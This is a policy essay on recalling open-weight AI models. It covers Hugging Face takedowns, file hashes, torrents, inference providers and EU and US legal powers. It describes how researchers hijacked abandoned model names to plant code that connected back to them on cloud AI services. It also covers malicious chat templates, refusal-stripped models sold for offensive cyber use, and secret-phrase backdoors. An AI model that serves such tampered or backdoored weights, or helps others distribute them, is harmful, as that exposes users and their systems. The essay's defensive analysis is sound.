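Hugging Face began making these decisions before it had rules for them. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on more than 130 million posts from a forum known for hate speech. Visitors to Hugging Face could download the model or try it on the site.

According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment three days after the release but said the model could stay if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the features that let people run it without technical skill. Staff later blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect toxic speech. Delangue's initial compromise would have met part of that objection, because it would have stopped casual visitors from running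 the model while people with the skill to download it could still have used it.

The company published a content policy that August and revised it in June 2023. Under the revised policy, staff consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. These criteria leave much to their judgement, and the results have been uneven.

In 2023, Hugging Face removed models that generated recordings of China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. Staff cited the licence of one model's voice-conversion software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". A co-founder, who removed one of the models himself, also cited Hugging Face's rule against impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, then the US president. The rule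 against impersonation should have covered those too.

Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the Chinese authorities had applied pressure. Hugging Face at first hid the name of the requester, then said after press coverage that the software's rights holder had asked for the removal. A few weeks before that coverage, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site.

Hugging Face was willing to remove a model because of a term in the licence of one of its components, and its policy covers any content that violates "an applicable License". A developer who wants to be able to recall a model for any reason could therefore write a licence that forbids anyone to redistribute a version after its withdrawal. Re-uploads of that version would then break both the licence and the platform's policy, and the developer wouldn't have to prove that the model was harmful.

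A case from October 2026 suggests that the wording on a model's page can matter as much as what the model does. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had altered to stop it refusing requests. The model's name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". Another altered GLM-5.3 from Audnai, whose name lacked that ending, stayed up behind a form that asks users to accept conditions. Audnai claims that this model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

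The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because other models with similar descriptions also stayed up. Another publisher describes its version of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and the model's creators say they have tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

There is a reasonable case for tolerating many of these models. The policy prohibits models designed for breaking into systems, but someone may remove a model's refusals for another purpose, such as testing their own company's defences. Anyone with the right skills can also make the same alteration at home. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals can do this but distinguishes it from offering the finished model to everyone. His point is a good one, since a takedown mainly makes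 the finished model harder to get. But it doesn't explain why a platform would remove one model and leave near-identical ones online.

Press attention seems to prompt some removals. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some tools for making fake nude images after earlier investigations by journalists. Many others remained, although its policy forbids sexual content made without consent. A developer who wants a re-upload removed may therefore do better by sending the platform a list of exact addresses than by making a general complaint, and sharing the list with a journalist may help further.

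Stokel-Walker writes that Hugging Face's handling of altered models has become more of an issue since Nvidia bought the company. Nvidia sells the processors on which many people run downloaded models, so it has a commercial reason to keep a wide choice available. But as a large listed company, it may also be more cautious about hosting hacking tools than Hugging Face was as a start-up. The GLM-5.3 removal doesn't show which of these will matter more.

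### When someone else takes the name

Deleting an account along with its models can expose programs that still try to download those models to attack. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's name followed by the model's name, and programs use that pair to fetch it. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the name of a deleted account becomes available again. An attacker can register it and upload a malicious model under the old model's name, which those programs may then download.

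The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They searched both catalogues for models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. In each case they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their own computers. When the cloud service deployed the model, they gained access to the environment it was running in. They removed the code afterwards and report no real attack of this kind.

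After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have gone. The scans protect Vertex AI's customers but not people who download models directly. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose publisher names anyone could register.

When a publisher deletes a model, users get an error that may prompt them to investigate. They get no error if the publisher first transfers the model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. The redirect works until the publisher deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name. The same line of code then fetches the attacker's model.

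This would be especially bad for a recall, because the programs still requesting the withdrawn model are the ones the developer most needs to reach. To prevent it, the developer can remove the weights but keep the account, and can also leave the repository in place with a notice that describes the flaw and links to the corrected version. An attacker can't register a name that is still in use, and anyone who investigates a failed download will find the notice.

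Saraf and Balassiano recommend that users protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact version or keeping a checked copy in their own storage. Both practices also block the developer's corrections, because the program keeps loading the faulty version. A business that does either needs someone to check the model's page from time to time, or it will learn of a recall late.

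## Finding re-uploads, compressed copies and torrents

A notice on the original page helps only people who return to that page, and someone who got the model from another account may never do so. The developer must find that account's copy before asking the account to remove or replace it. Searching for the model's name is a first step, but it misses renamed copies.

### What a file hash can match

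A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it can be used to identify exact copies even if they have a different name or uploader. A loader could check a file's hash against a list of withdrawn files. The most common version, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code whether the input is one word or a 700-gigabyte model. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident.

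Any change to the contents gives an unrelated hash, so comparing hashes can't show that two files are nearly the same. For example, the hash of the word "test" begins with 9f86d081, and the hash of "Test" begins with 532eaabd.

A case from November 2026 shows that matching file hashes can find identical copies of a model but miss altered ones. A security researcher called Root0ne found five malicious models on Hugging Face, from two accounts. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), one account had published three identical copies of a model, so the hash of one would have identified the other two. The other account changed the chat template of its two models twice, about nine hours apart. A chat template is a short program inside the model file that formats each conversation before the model processes it. Changing it leaves the weights alone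 but gives the file a new hash, so a blocklist made between the two changes would have missed the later versions.

Compression changes far more of the file, because it rounds almost every weight. Two people who compress the same model with different settings also get files with different hashes. A developer would therefore need a separate hash for every compressed copy, and would have to find each copy before computing its hash.

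A hosting platform can do somewhat better by matching parts of files. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, cuts files into small chunks and keeps each distinct chunk only once, so the company must already recognise identical data from different accounts. Whoever runs the *backups* account on Hugging Face, which openly stores other developers' models, relies on this when asking the company not to delete it, arguing in the account's description that its copies shouldn't take up extra storage. Hugging Face could use the same information to find a copy with an edited template, since nearly all the other chunks would match. This wouldn't find a compressed copy, because compression changes all of the chunks that hold weights.

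### Recognising an altered copy

The easiest clue to an altered copy is the base model its publisher names on the page. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models stripped of their safety training, traced the base model for all but 777 (6.3%) of 12,360 repositories. Most of those 777 were repackaged copies with invented names and no declared base. The clue therefore works well for publishers who want credit or downloads.

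When the labels are missing, comparing a copy's weights with the original's can show where the copy came from. Suppose four weights in the original are 0.31, −0.12, 0.58 and 0.07. A compressed copy that rounds to the nearest tenth stores 0.3, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, changing none of them by more than 0.03. In an unrelated model, the weights in the same positions might be −0.44, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.31. A close match across a million weights, unlike one across four, could not be luck. Fine-tuning usually shifts weights only a little, so the comparison should recognise most fine-tuned versions too. It would be less reliable for a model made by blending several others.

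A match shows that a copy descends from the recalled model, but not whether it still has the flaw. If the developer repaired the model by fine-tuning it, the corrected version will resemble the original as closely as a faulty copy does. To tell them apart, someone has to run the copy on an input that exposes the flaw. This test works on any version, however altered, but it takes more computing than matching does, and the tester has to know which input to try. If the flaw is a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, the attacker may be the only one who knows that phrase.

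Searching an entire platform this way would take a manageable amount of data. Root0ne's scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained files in GGUF, a format often used for compressed models, with weights totaling 2.56 petabytes. Downloading all of them would be expensive, but one megabyte from each repository comes to about 226 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. Hugging Face already stores the files, so it would not need to download the samples.

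### The models that Civitai banned

A search by hash found thousands of re-uploads after Civitai banned models of real people. Civitai imposed the ban in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, because many people were using the models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data from the site and found that it deleted at least 50,000 of these models. They gave 404 Media a list with each model's name, old address and SHA-256 hash.

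Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would have found none of the re-uploads, because they had names such as "LORA" or "Test model". The archivists kept a separate index that linked each old name, address and hash to the new location. 404 Media checked the researchers' list against that index and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

That is about 10% of the deleted models (5,000 out of 50,000). The true share that survived is probably higher, because the 5,000 leaves out copies on other sites, copies on private disks and anything missing from the index, and hundreds of people were still finding and uploading models when 404 Media published its article. But Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and if it deleted 60,000, the same 5,000 would be about 8%. The 10% is a lower bound only if the number of deletions was close to 50,000.

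Even so, up to 90% of the models had not turned up on the largest hosting platform about two months after the ban, despite an organised effort with its own software for uploading in batches. The ban seems to have made many models harder to obtain. Its effect on use would be smaller if the archivists saved the most popular models first, as they had good reason to, because 10% of the models could then account for much more than 10% of the use.

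Hugging Face could have run the same search. It already has a SHA-256 hash for the model files it stores, so comparing those with a list of 50,000 hashes would be a small job. Deciding what to do with the matches would take longer. Its policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that expressly bans models of real people. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire. Staff would have to review the matches, though many would be easy to decide. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, most of the files it discussed had names or descriptions showing they were meant for use with pornographic image generators.

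Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week later. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, then told Transformer that anyone who knew of such content should report it on the site or by email. She did not respond when asked whether the company was looking for it itself. Transformer sent a list of web addresses, and by 24 July 2025 Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the listed models. A few users had uploaded much of the collection, and their accounts stayed open.

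Transformer reported in its follow-up that most of the accounts it had identified still seemed to exist in June 2026, although some or all of their content was gone. That summer the European non-profit AI Forensics examined Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where users run apps. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited moderated their output at all. AI Forensics also found almost nothing to stop people uploading tools for making sexual images without consent.

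Hugging Face's policy director, Irene Solaiman, defended the openness behind this in an interview about attacks on AI platforms, covered in Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. She acknowledged that the site has to be permissive towards contributors, even if a few troublemakers cause problems for others. Letting only verified members publish models would make repeat uploaders easier to ban, but it would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. A hash check on new uploads would burden ordinary contributors much less, since it affects only people who upload a file that is already on the list.

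### Who makes the compressed copies

A few accounts also publish a large share of the compressed copies on Hugging Face, at least for models without safety training. To find these models, 10a Labs searched the site for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and excluded about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 copies per original.

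No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The search relied mainly on words that publishers use to advertise such models, so it would probably have missed a copy called "Test model". It covered Hugging Face but not the Chinese hosting platform ModelScope or anyone's private storage. The totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The distribution across accounts is probably more reliable, because the largest accounts operate openly.

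Three accounts, mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov, published 52% of the compressed copies. The table shows how much would have disappeared if the largest accounts had been removed and nobody had replaced their files.

| Accounts removed | Compressed copies removed | Share of all compressed copies | Copies left | Copies left per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 8,164 | 2.4 |
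| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | 7,228 | 2.1 |
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 5,259 | 1.5 |
| The three largest | 4,205 | 52% | 3,959 | 1.1 |
| The five largest | 4,550 | 56% | 3,614 | 1.0 |

Removing the three largest accounts would eliminate half the compressed copies, but the originals would remain, along with more than one compressed copy of each on average. Removing the next two largest accounts would eliminate only another 345 copies. The remaining accounts number more than 1,000 and average fewer than four copies each, so finding them one by one would take far more work for each copy removed.

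The averages hide large differences between models. One producer, huihui-ai, had published 192 of the originals, and other accounts had made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, an average of more than nine each. The other originals averaged fewer than two. Closing the big accounts would therefore probably leave some obscure models with no compressed copy, while the best-known models stayed available from several places. If the aim is to make a dangerous model harder to get, this would affect the wrong models, since most people look for the well-known ones.

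10a Labs is right that the supply of uncensored models is most concentrated among redistributors, but that alone doesn't justify platforms closing their accounts. RichardErkhov had published 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models, so closing the account would also have removed over 25,000 others. Removing only the 364 repositories would have had the same effect on uncensored models and kept the rest available.

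The nearest thing to a test is the disappearance of Triangle104, whose profile and models have gone from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected the data for its study. It is unclear from the study whether the owner or the platform removed them. 10a Labs writes that copies of the account's 936 compressed files survive elsewhere, but it gives no count and names no examples, so the claim is plausible but not yet established.

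Users may not need those particular files. As long as an original remains online, anyone with the right software can compress it again. Mradermacher takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far, so someone who wants a missing Triangle104 version can ask for a new one. A developer who had recorded the hashes of Triangle104's files would probably not recognise the replacement.

### Torrent mirrors

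Some people are now trying to preserve models without relying on Hugging Face by sharing them as torrents. They use BitTorrent, the protocol Mistral AI used to release Mixtral 8x7B. A developer can ask the website that lists a torrent to remove it, but seeders, the computers that have the whole file and offer it to others, can keep sharing it without the website.

One such project, Pirate Face, promises links that "can never be taken down" and advertises more than 669,000 eligible models on its home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*. Hugging Face had more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), so Pirate Face considers roughly 22% of them eligible. But "eligible" seems to refer to a model's licence, not to whether anyone is sharing it. Pirate Face selects models under permissive licences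 (Apache 2.0 and MIT), so the models' developers would find it as hard to object on copyright grounds as Microsoft would with Mage-Flow.

The seeder counts, though, are low. Eight of the nine models on Pirate Face's trending list are listed with between one and nine seeders, and the ninth has no count. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has seven, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model, has one. Other parts of the page show 1,240 or 1,800 seeders, but these seem to be mock-ups. An illustration next to one of them presents the SHA-256 hash of the word "test" as the hash of a 6.7-gigabyte model file.

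If each seeder has a 50% chance of still being online in a year, independently of the others, a model with one seeder has a 50% chance of remaining available and a model with seven has a 99% chance. The 50% is invented, but the calculation shows why a few committed people can keep a popular model available, while a single seeder is unreliable. Seeder counts might rise after a takedown. Few people currently have a reason to seed, because Pirate Face's downloads also draw on Hugging Face while the original is there, and anyone with the same file on a private disk could start seeding later.

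LibreAGI, a members-only torrent site, is far smaller but rewards members for preserving rare models. Park's *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, examined the site's public catalogue on 30 November 2026 and found 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes. Hugging Face has about 100,000 times as many models. In 23 of the LibreAGI entries, someone had removed the model's refusals. Members earn credit for seeding, at four times the normal rate when only one live copy of a model is left.

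Park compared all 33 entries with their sources and found that the file sizes and hashes matched. All 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face and ungated, so LibreAGI had not yet preserved a model that people could no longer get there. Its catalogue contains enough information for someone else to rebuild the sharing network if the site closed, so removing the site would not necessarily end the sharing.

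Torrents are hard to recall mainly because nobody can correct one. A torrent's identity depends on the contents of its files, so a corrected model needs a new torrent, and people sharing the old one keep sharing the faulty version. But because the files are identical to the originals, a developer can publish the hashes of the faulty version, and anyone who got the model by torrent can check whether they have that version. LibreAGI's staff review each upload, so the developer could also ask them to attach a warning. They may well agree if the flaw endangers their own members.

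### When chasing copies is worthwhile

Finding and removing copies can reduce casual use because most people take whatever is easiest to install. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models without safety training, and found that 43% mention Ollama in their instructions while only 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. One family of models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it through a single command. The number of new applications also began to rise quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama's catalogue matured and several months before the production of such models surged. The timing fits the other figures but doesn't prove that Ollama caused the rise, since people were building more AI applications of every kind.

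A developer should start with the copies that are easiest to install, not simply with the account that has the most files. Otherwise, an easily installed copy may stay available after the original is removed. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories that held the malicious models of November 2026, but Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama with its harmful template intact.

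The case for removal is strongest when casual users do much of the harm. AI Forensics put an image-editing app on Hugging Face that collected requests without producing any images. In a week it received 1,081 submissions, and 73% were sexual, although nothing in the app's labels suggested sexual use. Many of those people had probably tried the first app they found. If Hugging Face removed the tools that are easy to find, some would give up, though others would learn of the archivists' index. Transformer's reporters easily found the banned Civitai models through the index, so neutral names add only a little effort for someone who knows about the index.

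If a model could help a skilled attacker cause a catastrophe, removing copies is still worthwhile because it delays some people and takes only a few emails. But fewer search results don't mean the danger has passed. A determined attacker can still use a torrent, and other models may provide the same help. Early in 2026, people were adding between 879 and 1,077 repositories connected with uncensored models to Hugging Face each month, or roughly 30 a day, so a search that was complete in January would be well out of date by March.

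If a flaw harms the model's own users, the developer can instead send the same accounts the corrected weights and ask them to replace their compressed versions and put a warning on the old pages. Mradermacher and similar publishers compress other people's models as a service and have no obvious interest in distributing a broken one. One message to a large redistributor might get the corrected version to many people who never visit the developer's page. For example, people who got their copy of Llama from Unsloth may return to Unsloth's page for the next version.

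The developer can reasonably stop looking for copies once every faulty copy that appears in a search for the model on Hugging Face and Ollama carries a warning. It can then repeat the search every few weeks. Going further means tracking down people who deliberately kept the old version, most of whom already know it was withdrawn.

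## Legal orders and the companies that run the model for others

Someone who deliberately keeps an old version of a model also needs a machine that can run it. The largest open-weight models need several expensive server chips, so many users pay an inference provider to run them instead. A developer can write to a dozen of these companies in a morning to ask them to stop running a model, and a government can order those in its territory to do so.

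### Why the largest models run on servers

A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, a model with 750 billion weights needs 750 gigabytes, and a model with 8 billion weights needs 8 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, they need 375 and 4 gigabytes.

The table adds two real models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek-R1's size comes from the National Security Policy Center (2025). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The last column assumes Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

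| Model | Weights | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100 chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 336 GB | 5 |
| Large model | 750 billion | 750 GB | 375 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums, because each conversation takes up memory too. An ordinary laptop can hold the small model at either precision. Even after compression, the 750-billion-weight model needs five chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A hobbyist could load it into a workstation with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but it would answer slowly.

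Companies can afford the hardware to run a model themselves more easily than individuals can. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyse the July break-in and ran it on its own machines (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*), so no inference provider could have switched off that copy.

However, a lot of use does pass through providers. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models, most of the leading ones with open weights, accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter handles only hosted requests, so its figures exclude use on private machines. Alibaba's Qwen family has been downloaded more than a billion times, according to the same article, and several Qwen models are small enough to run on a laptop. Acting through providers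 would probably restrict use of Kimi K3 much more than use of a small Qwen model.

An inference provider can stop serving the model, or it can load the corrected weights under the same name, so that every customer gets the repaired model without installing anything. If no repair exists yet, it can run a classifier in front of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or limit the model to customers it has checked. It has its customers' billing details and can write to them. If it runs versions that customers fine-tuned themselves, it would have to ask those customers to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model.

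The developer often has no right to insist on any of this. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, for example, so providers can run it for as long as they like. A provider might still comply because it doesn't want to sell a model with a known backdoor. It has less reason to comply if the flaw harms only third parties and its competitors are still selling the model.

### Google takes Gemma out of AI Studio

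In autumn 2025, a senator's complaint led Google to restrict access to Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had told the company in a letter that Gemma invented a criminal allegation against her and supported it with links to nonexistent news articles. Google announced on 31 October that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, "to prevent confusion", VentureBeat reported.

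TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quotes Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use Google had never intended. AI Studio already required users to attest that they were developers, but this evidently hadn't kept other people out.

Removing Gemma from a website didn't stop developers from using it through Google's API, which lets their programs send requests to the model, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). The removal also couldn't alter the copies people had downloaded. It made Gemma harder for casual visitors to use but didn't correct the model, so an app that used the API could have repeated the false allegation the next day.

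Removing that access was still worthwhile, because the harm from a false claim about a real person depends more on how many people read it than on how many copies of the model could produce it. Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025) quotes an Ars Technica report that describes AI Studio as the place where Gemma was most accessible, and casual visitors are probably more likely than developers to believe an invented news story.

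On 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced a second letter accusing Google of failing to respond meaningfully (*Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). Google could have gone further on its own servers, for example by blocking requests for criminal allegations against named people.

### What the EU can require

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a formal power to ask a provider to recall a general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The official text, on the Commission's own *Article 93* page, allows three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to meet its ordinary duties under the AI Act. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can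 also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

In Article 93, "provider" means the company that develops the model or puts it on the market under its own name. The term doesn't cover an inference provider that only runs the model. The Commission could therefore send Meta a request about Llama, but it could not use Article 93 to order a cloud company to stop running Llama.

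Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would usually take smaller steps first. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

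A developer of open weights could fully comply with a request to withdraw a model from its own page by removing the files and leaving a notice. A request to restrict the model to users outside the EU would be harder to meet. The developer could require users to apply for access and reject those who name an EU country, but applicants could give a false country.

To comply with a request for a recall, the developer could email everyone on its access list, publish the hashes of the faulty files, ask inference providers to load a corrected version, and ask large redistributors to replace their compressed copies. Most downloaded copies might still remain in use. Since the Act defines a recall by what it aims to achieve, the developer could argue that it had complied anyway. The Commission would avoid that argument by listing the steps it wanted, with a deadline for each, instead of asking for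 "a recall".

It is unclear whether the Commission has made any request under Article 93. The article doesn't require it to announce one, and a dialogue with a developer could begin without outsiders knowing. Binding commitments may be more useful than recall requests, because they can also cover a developer's next model. If a company promised to run its next model on its own servers for two months before publishing the weights, the Commission would have time to act while a recall could still reach every user.

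Fines also work only if the developer has something to lose in Europe. Meta does a lot of business there, but a small foreign lab that gives its weights away and has no European customers could ignore the request. The Commission would then have to rely on others to remove the model.

### What the United States has done and considered

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic in a single letter to disable two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did so. The order never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, according to the National Law Review. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the worldwide shutdown at 18 days.

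The legal basis was doubtful even for a closed model. US export rules control the release of technology to foreigners, but the government had classed cloud computing as a service outside those rules, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The argument for controlling open weights is weaker still, since the rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has published for anyone to obtain. The Biden administration's January 2025 control on model weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained at the time. The Trump administration removed that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

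Officials have also considered restricting Chinese models through sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on US companies hosting the models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. The Commerce Department had drafted rules by the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3's release in July 2026 strengthened the position of those who supported restrictions. The White House preferred to ban particular models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which cites the New York Times.

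Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that both sanctions and the Entity List were under consideration, Uren reports. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. Adding Moonshot to it would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not by itself forbid an American inference provider from running weights that Moonshot had already published. Financial sanctions, which prohibit dealings with the company, would probably scare more providers into dropping the model.

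At the start of December 2026, no general US ban on Chinese open-weight models appeared to be in force. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau had announced the latest major measure, which concerned access to American chips in foreign data centres (BIS, 2026). Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, notes that the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

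Of the options, making hosts liable comes closest to a recall tool. If a provider became liable for harm from a flaw thirty days after the developer published a warning, it would have a financial reason to install the corrected version, whichever country the developer came from. Most of the reported American proposals instead target models because they are Chinese, so they would remove sound Chinese models along with faulty ones and leave faulty American models in service.

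Heavy liability could also push customers towards less careful companies. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, predicted that regulators would create enough legal risk to deter regulated businesses from using Chinese models, but warned that scaring the largest cloud companies away from those models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". OpenAI competes with Chinese models, so Ball has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of restricting them.

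### The dispute over bans

MacCarthy (2026) makes the strongest case for a ban in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment, whatever their country of origin, but considers a blanket ban on open models a terrible idea. In his view, people who want a banned model would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies. He compares the result to gun control, which doesn't disarm everyone but still reduces harm.

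The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposite view. He argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding Americans while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." Peng is right that people could download the files despite a ban, but anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 still needs at least eighteen H100 chips or their equivalent to run it at full speed, and may well have to rent them.

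Khawam takes a position between the two, arguing that export controls can still work after publication, but only at chokepoints where a model's users depend on something a government can control. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly thinks the debate pays too much attention to chips and too little to the cloud services, APIs and identity systems through which people use AI. This is a good description of how to recall a large hosted model, but it is less helpful for a model that people run at home.

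In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras opposes a categorical ban on Chinese open models. He cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator has an interest in keeping its companies' costs low, but the survey still suggests that a broad ban would disrupt many businesses that had done nothing wrong.

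He also asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, to a version improved by a US start-up, and to a derivative hosted in Europe. A recall faces the same difficulties. If an order covers only the original file, a provider could load a fine-tuned copy with the same flaw, but an order covering every descendant would also prohibit repaired versions. An order would work better if it described the flaw and included a test for it, so that any version that passed could stay in service.

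Schnapper-Casteras would rather have the government prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict access to chips, and let federal agencies decline to buy particular models. These measures may suit the dispute over whether Chinese companies copied American models, but they would do much less to take a faulty model out of service, because prosecuting its developer doesn't change the copies that providers are running. Only the purchasing rule would directly end any use of the model, and only within federal agencies.

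### Offshore hosts

MacCarthy accepts that the main gap in a US ban would be companies and data centres abroad. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of a large model's use passes through providers that US law can reach, 5% through offshore providers and 15% through users' own hardware. If the providers within US reach stop offering the model and none of their customers move, use falls by 80%. But if a quarter of those customers move offshore and another tenth set up their own servers, use falls by only 0.80 × 0.65, or 52%. The real shares would depend on how many customers had contracts or data rules that kept them with an approved provider.

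MacCarthy's remedy is to cooperate with other countries, especially China, on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. That could work for a model that both the US and Chinese governments feared, but it seems less likely to in a commercial dispute, or for a model that the United States considered dangerous and China considered a successful export.

The United States can also reach offshore hosts by controlling exports of American chips. Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is about the maximum computing power of 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule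 also covers data centre customers that train or provide models for those companies. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the data centre serves, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

In Japan, which isn't one of those five countries, the rule would affect a data centre running Kimi K3 on Moonshot's behalf only above a high threshold. 750 H100 chips could hold about forty copies of the model at 4 bits per weight. A Japanese company that downloaded the free weights and sold access to European customers on its own account would probably fall outside the licence requirement, because it would not be providing computing to or for a Chinese company. The government could write a similar rule about particular models, but it would have to find out what every foreign data centre was running.

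A court might also reject that approach. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority.

### Copies on private and rented machines

MacCarthy claims that people would need a platform or a cloud company. This is wrong for small models, which run on laptops and fit on a memory stick, but nearly right for Kimi K3, because few people own the hardware to run it.

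A cloud company may not know that a large model is running on its machines. If the company runs the model itself and sells access to it, it can switch the model off for every customer. But if a customer rents a bare machine and installs the model, the company sees only that the machine is doing calculations, and would have to inspect the customer's files to identify the model. Many customers would object to that, often because their own confidential data is on the same machine. A ban could require customers to declare what they run, but people using the model for a crime would lie.

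A ban on use would still remove many copies from companies' own servers. Banks with lawyers and auditors, and most listed companies, would delete a prohibited model even if no official could see it. The remaining copies would mainly belong to hobbyists, small firms that hadn't heard of the ban, and criminals. Export controls alone would do less, because they restrict transfers to foreigners. Just Security argues that controls on open models would do little to prevent domestic misuse, while forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a download.

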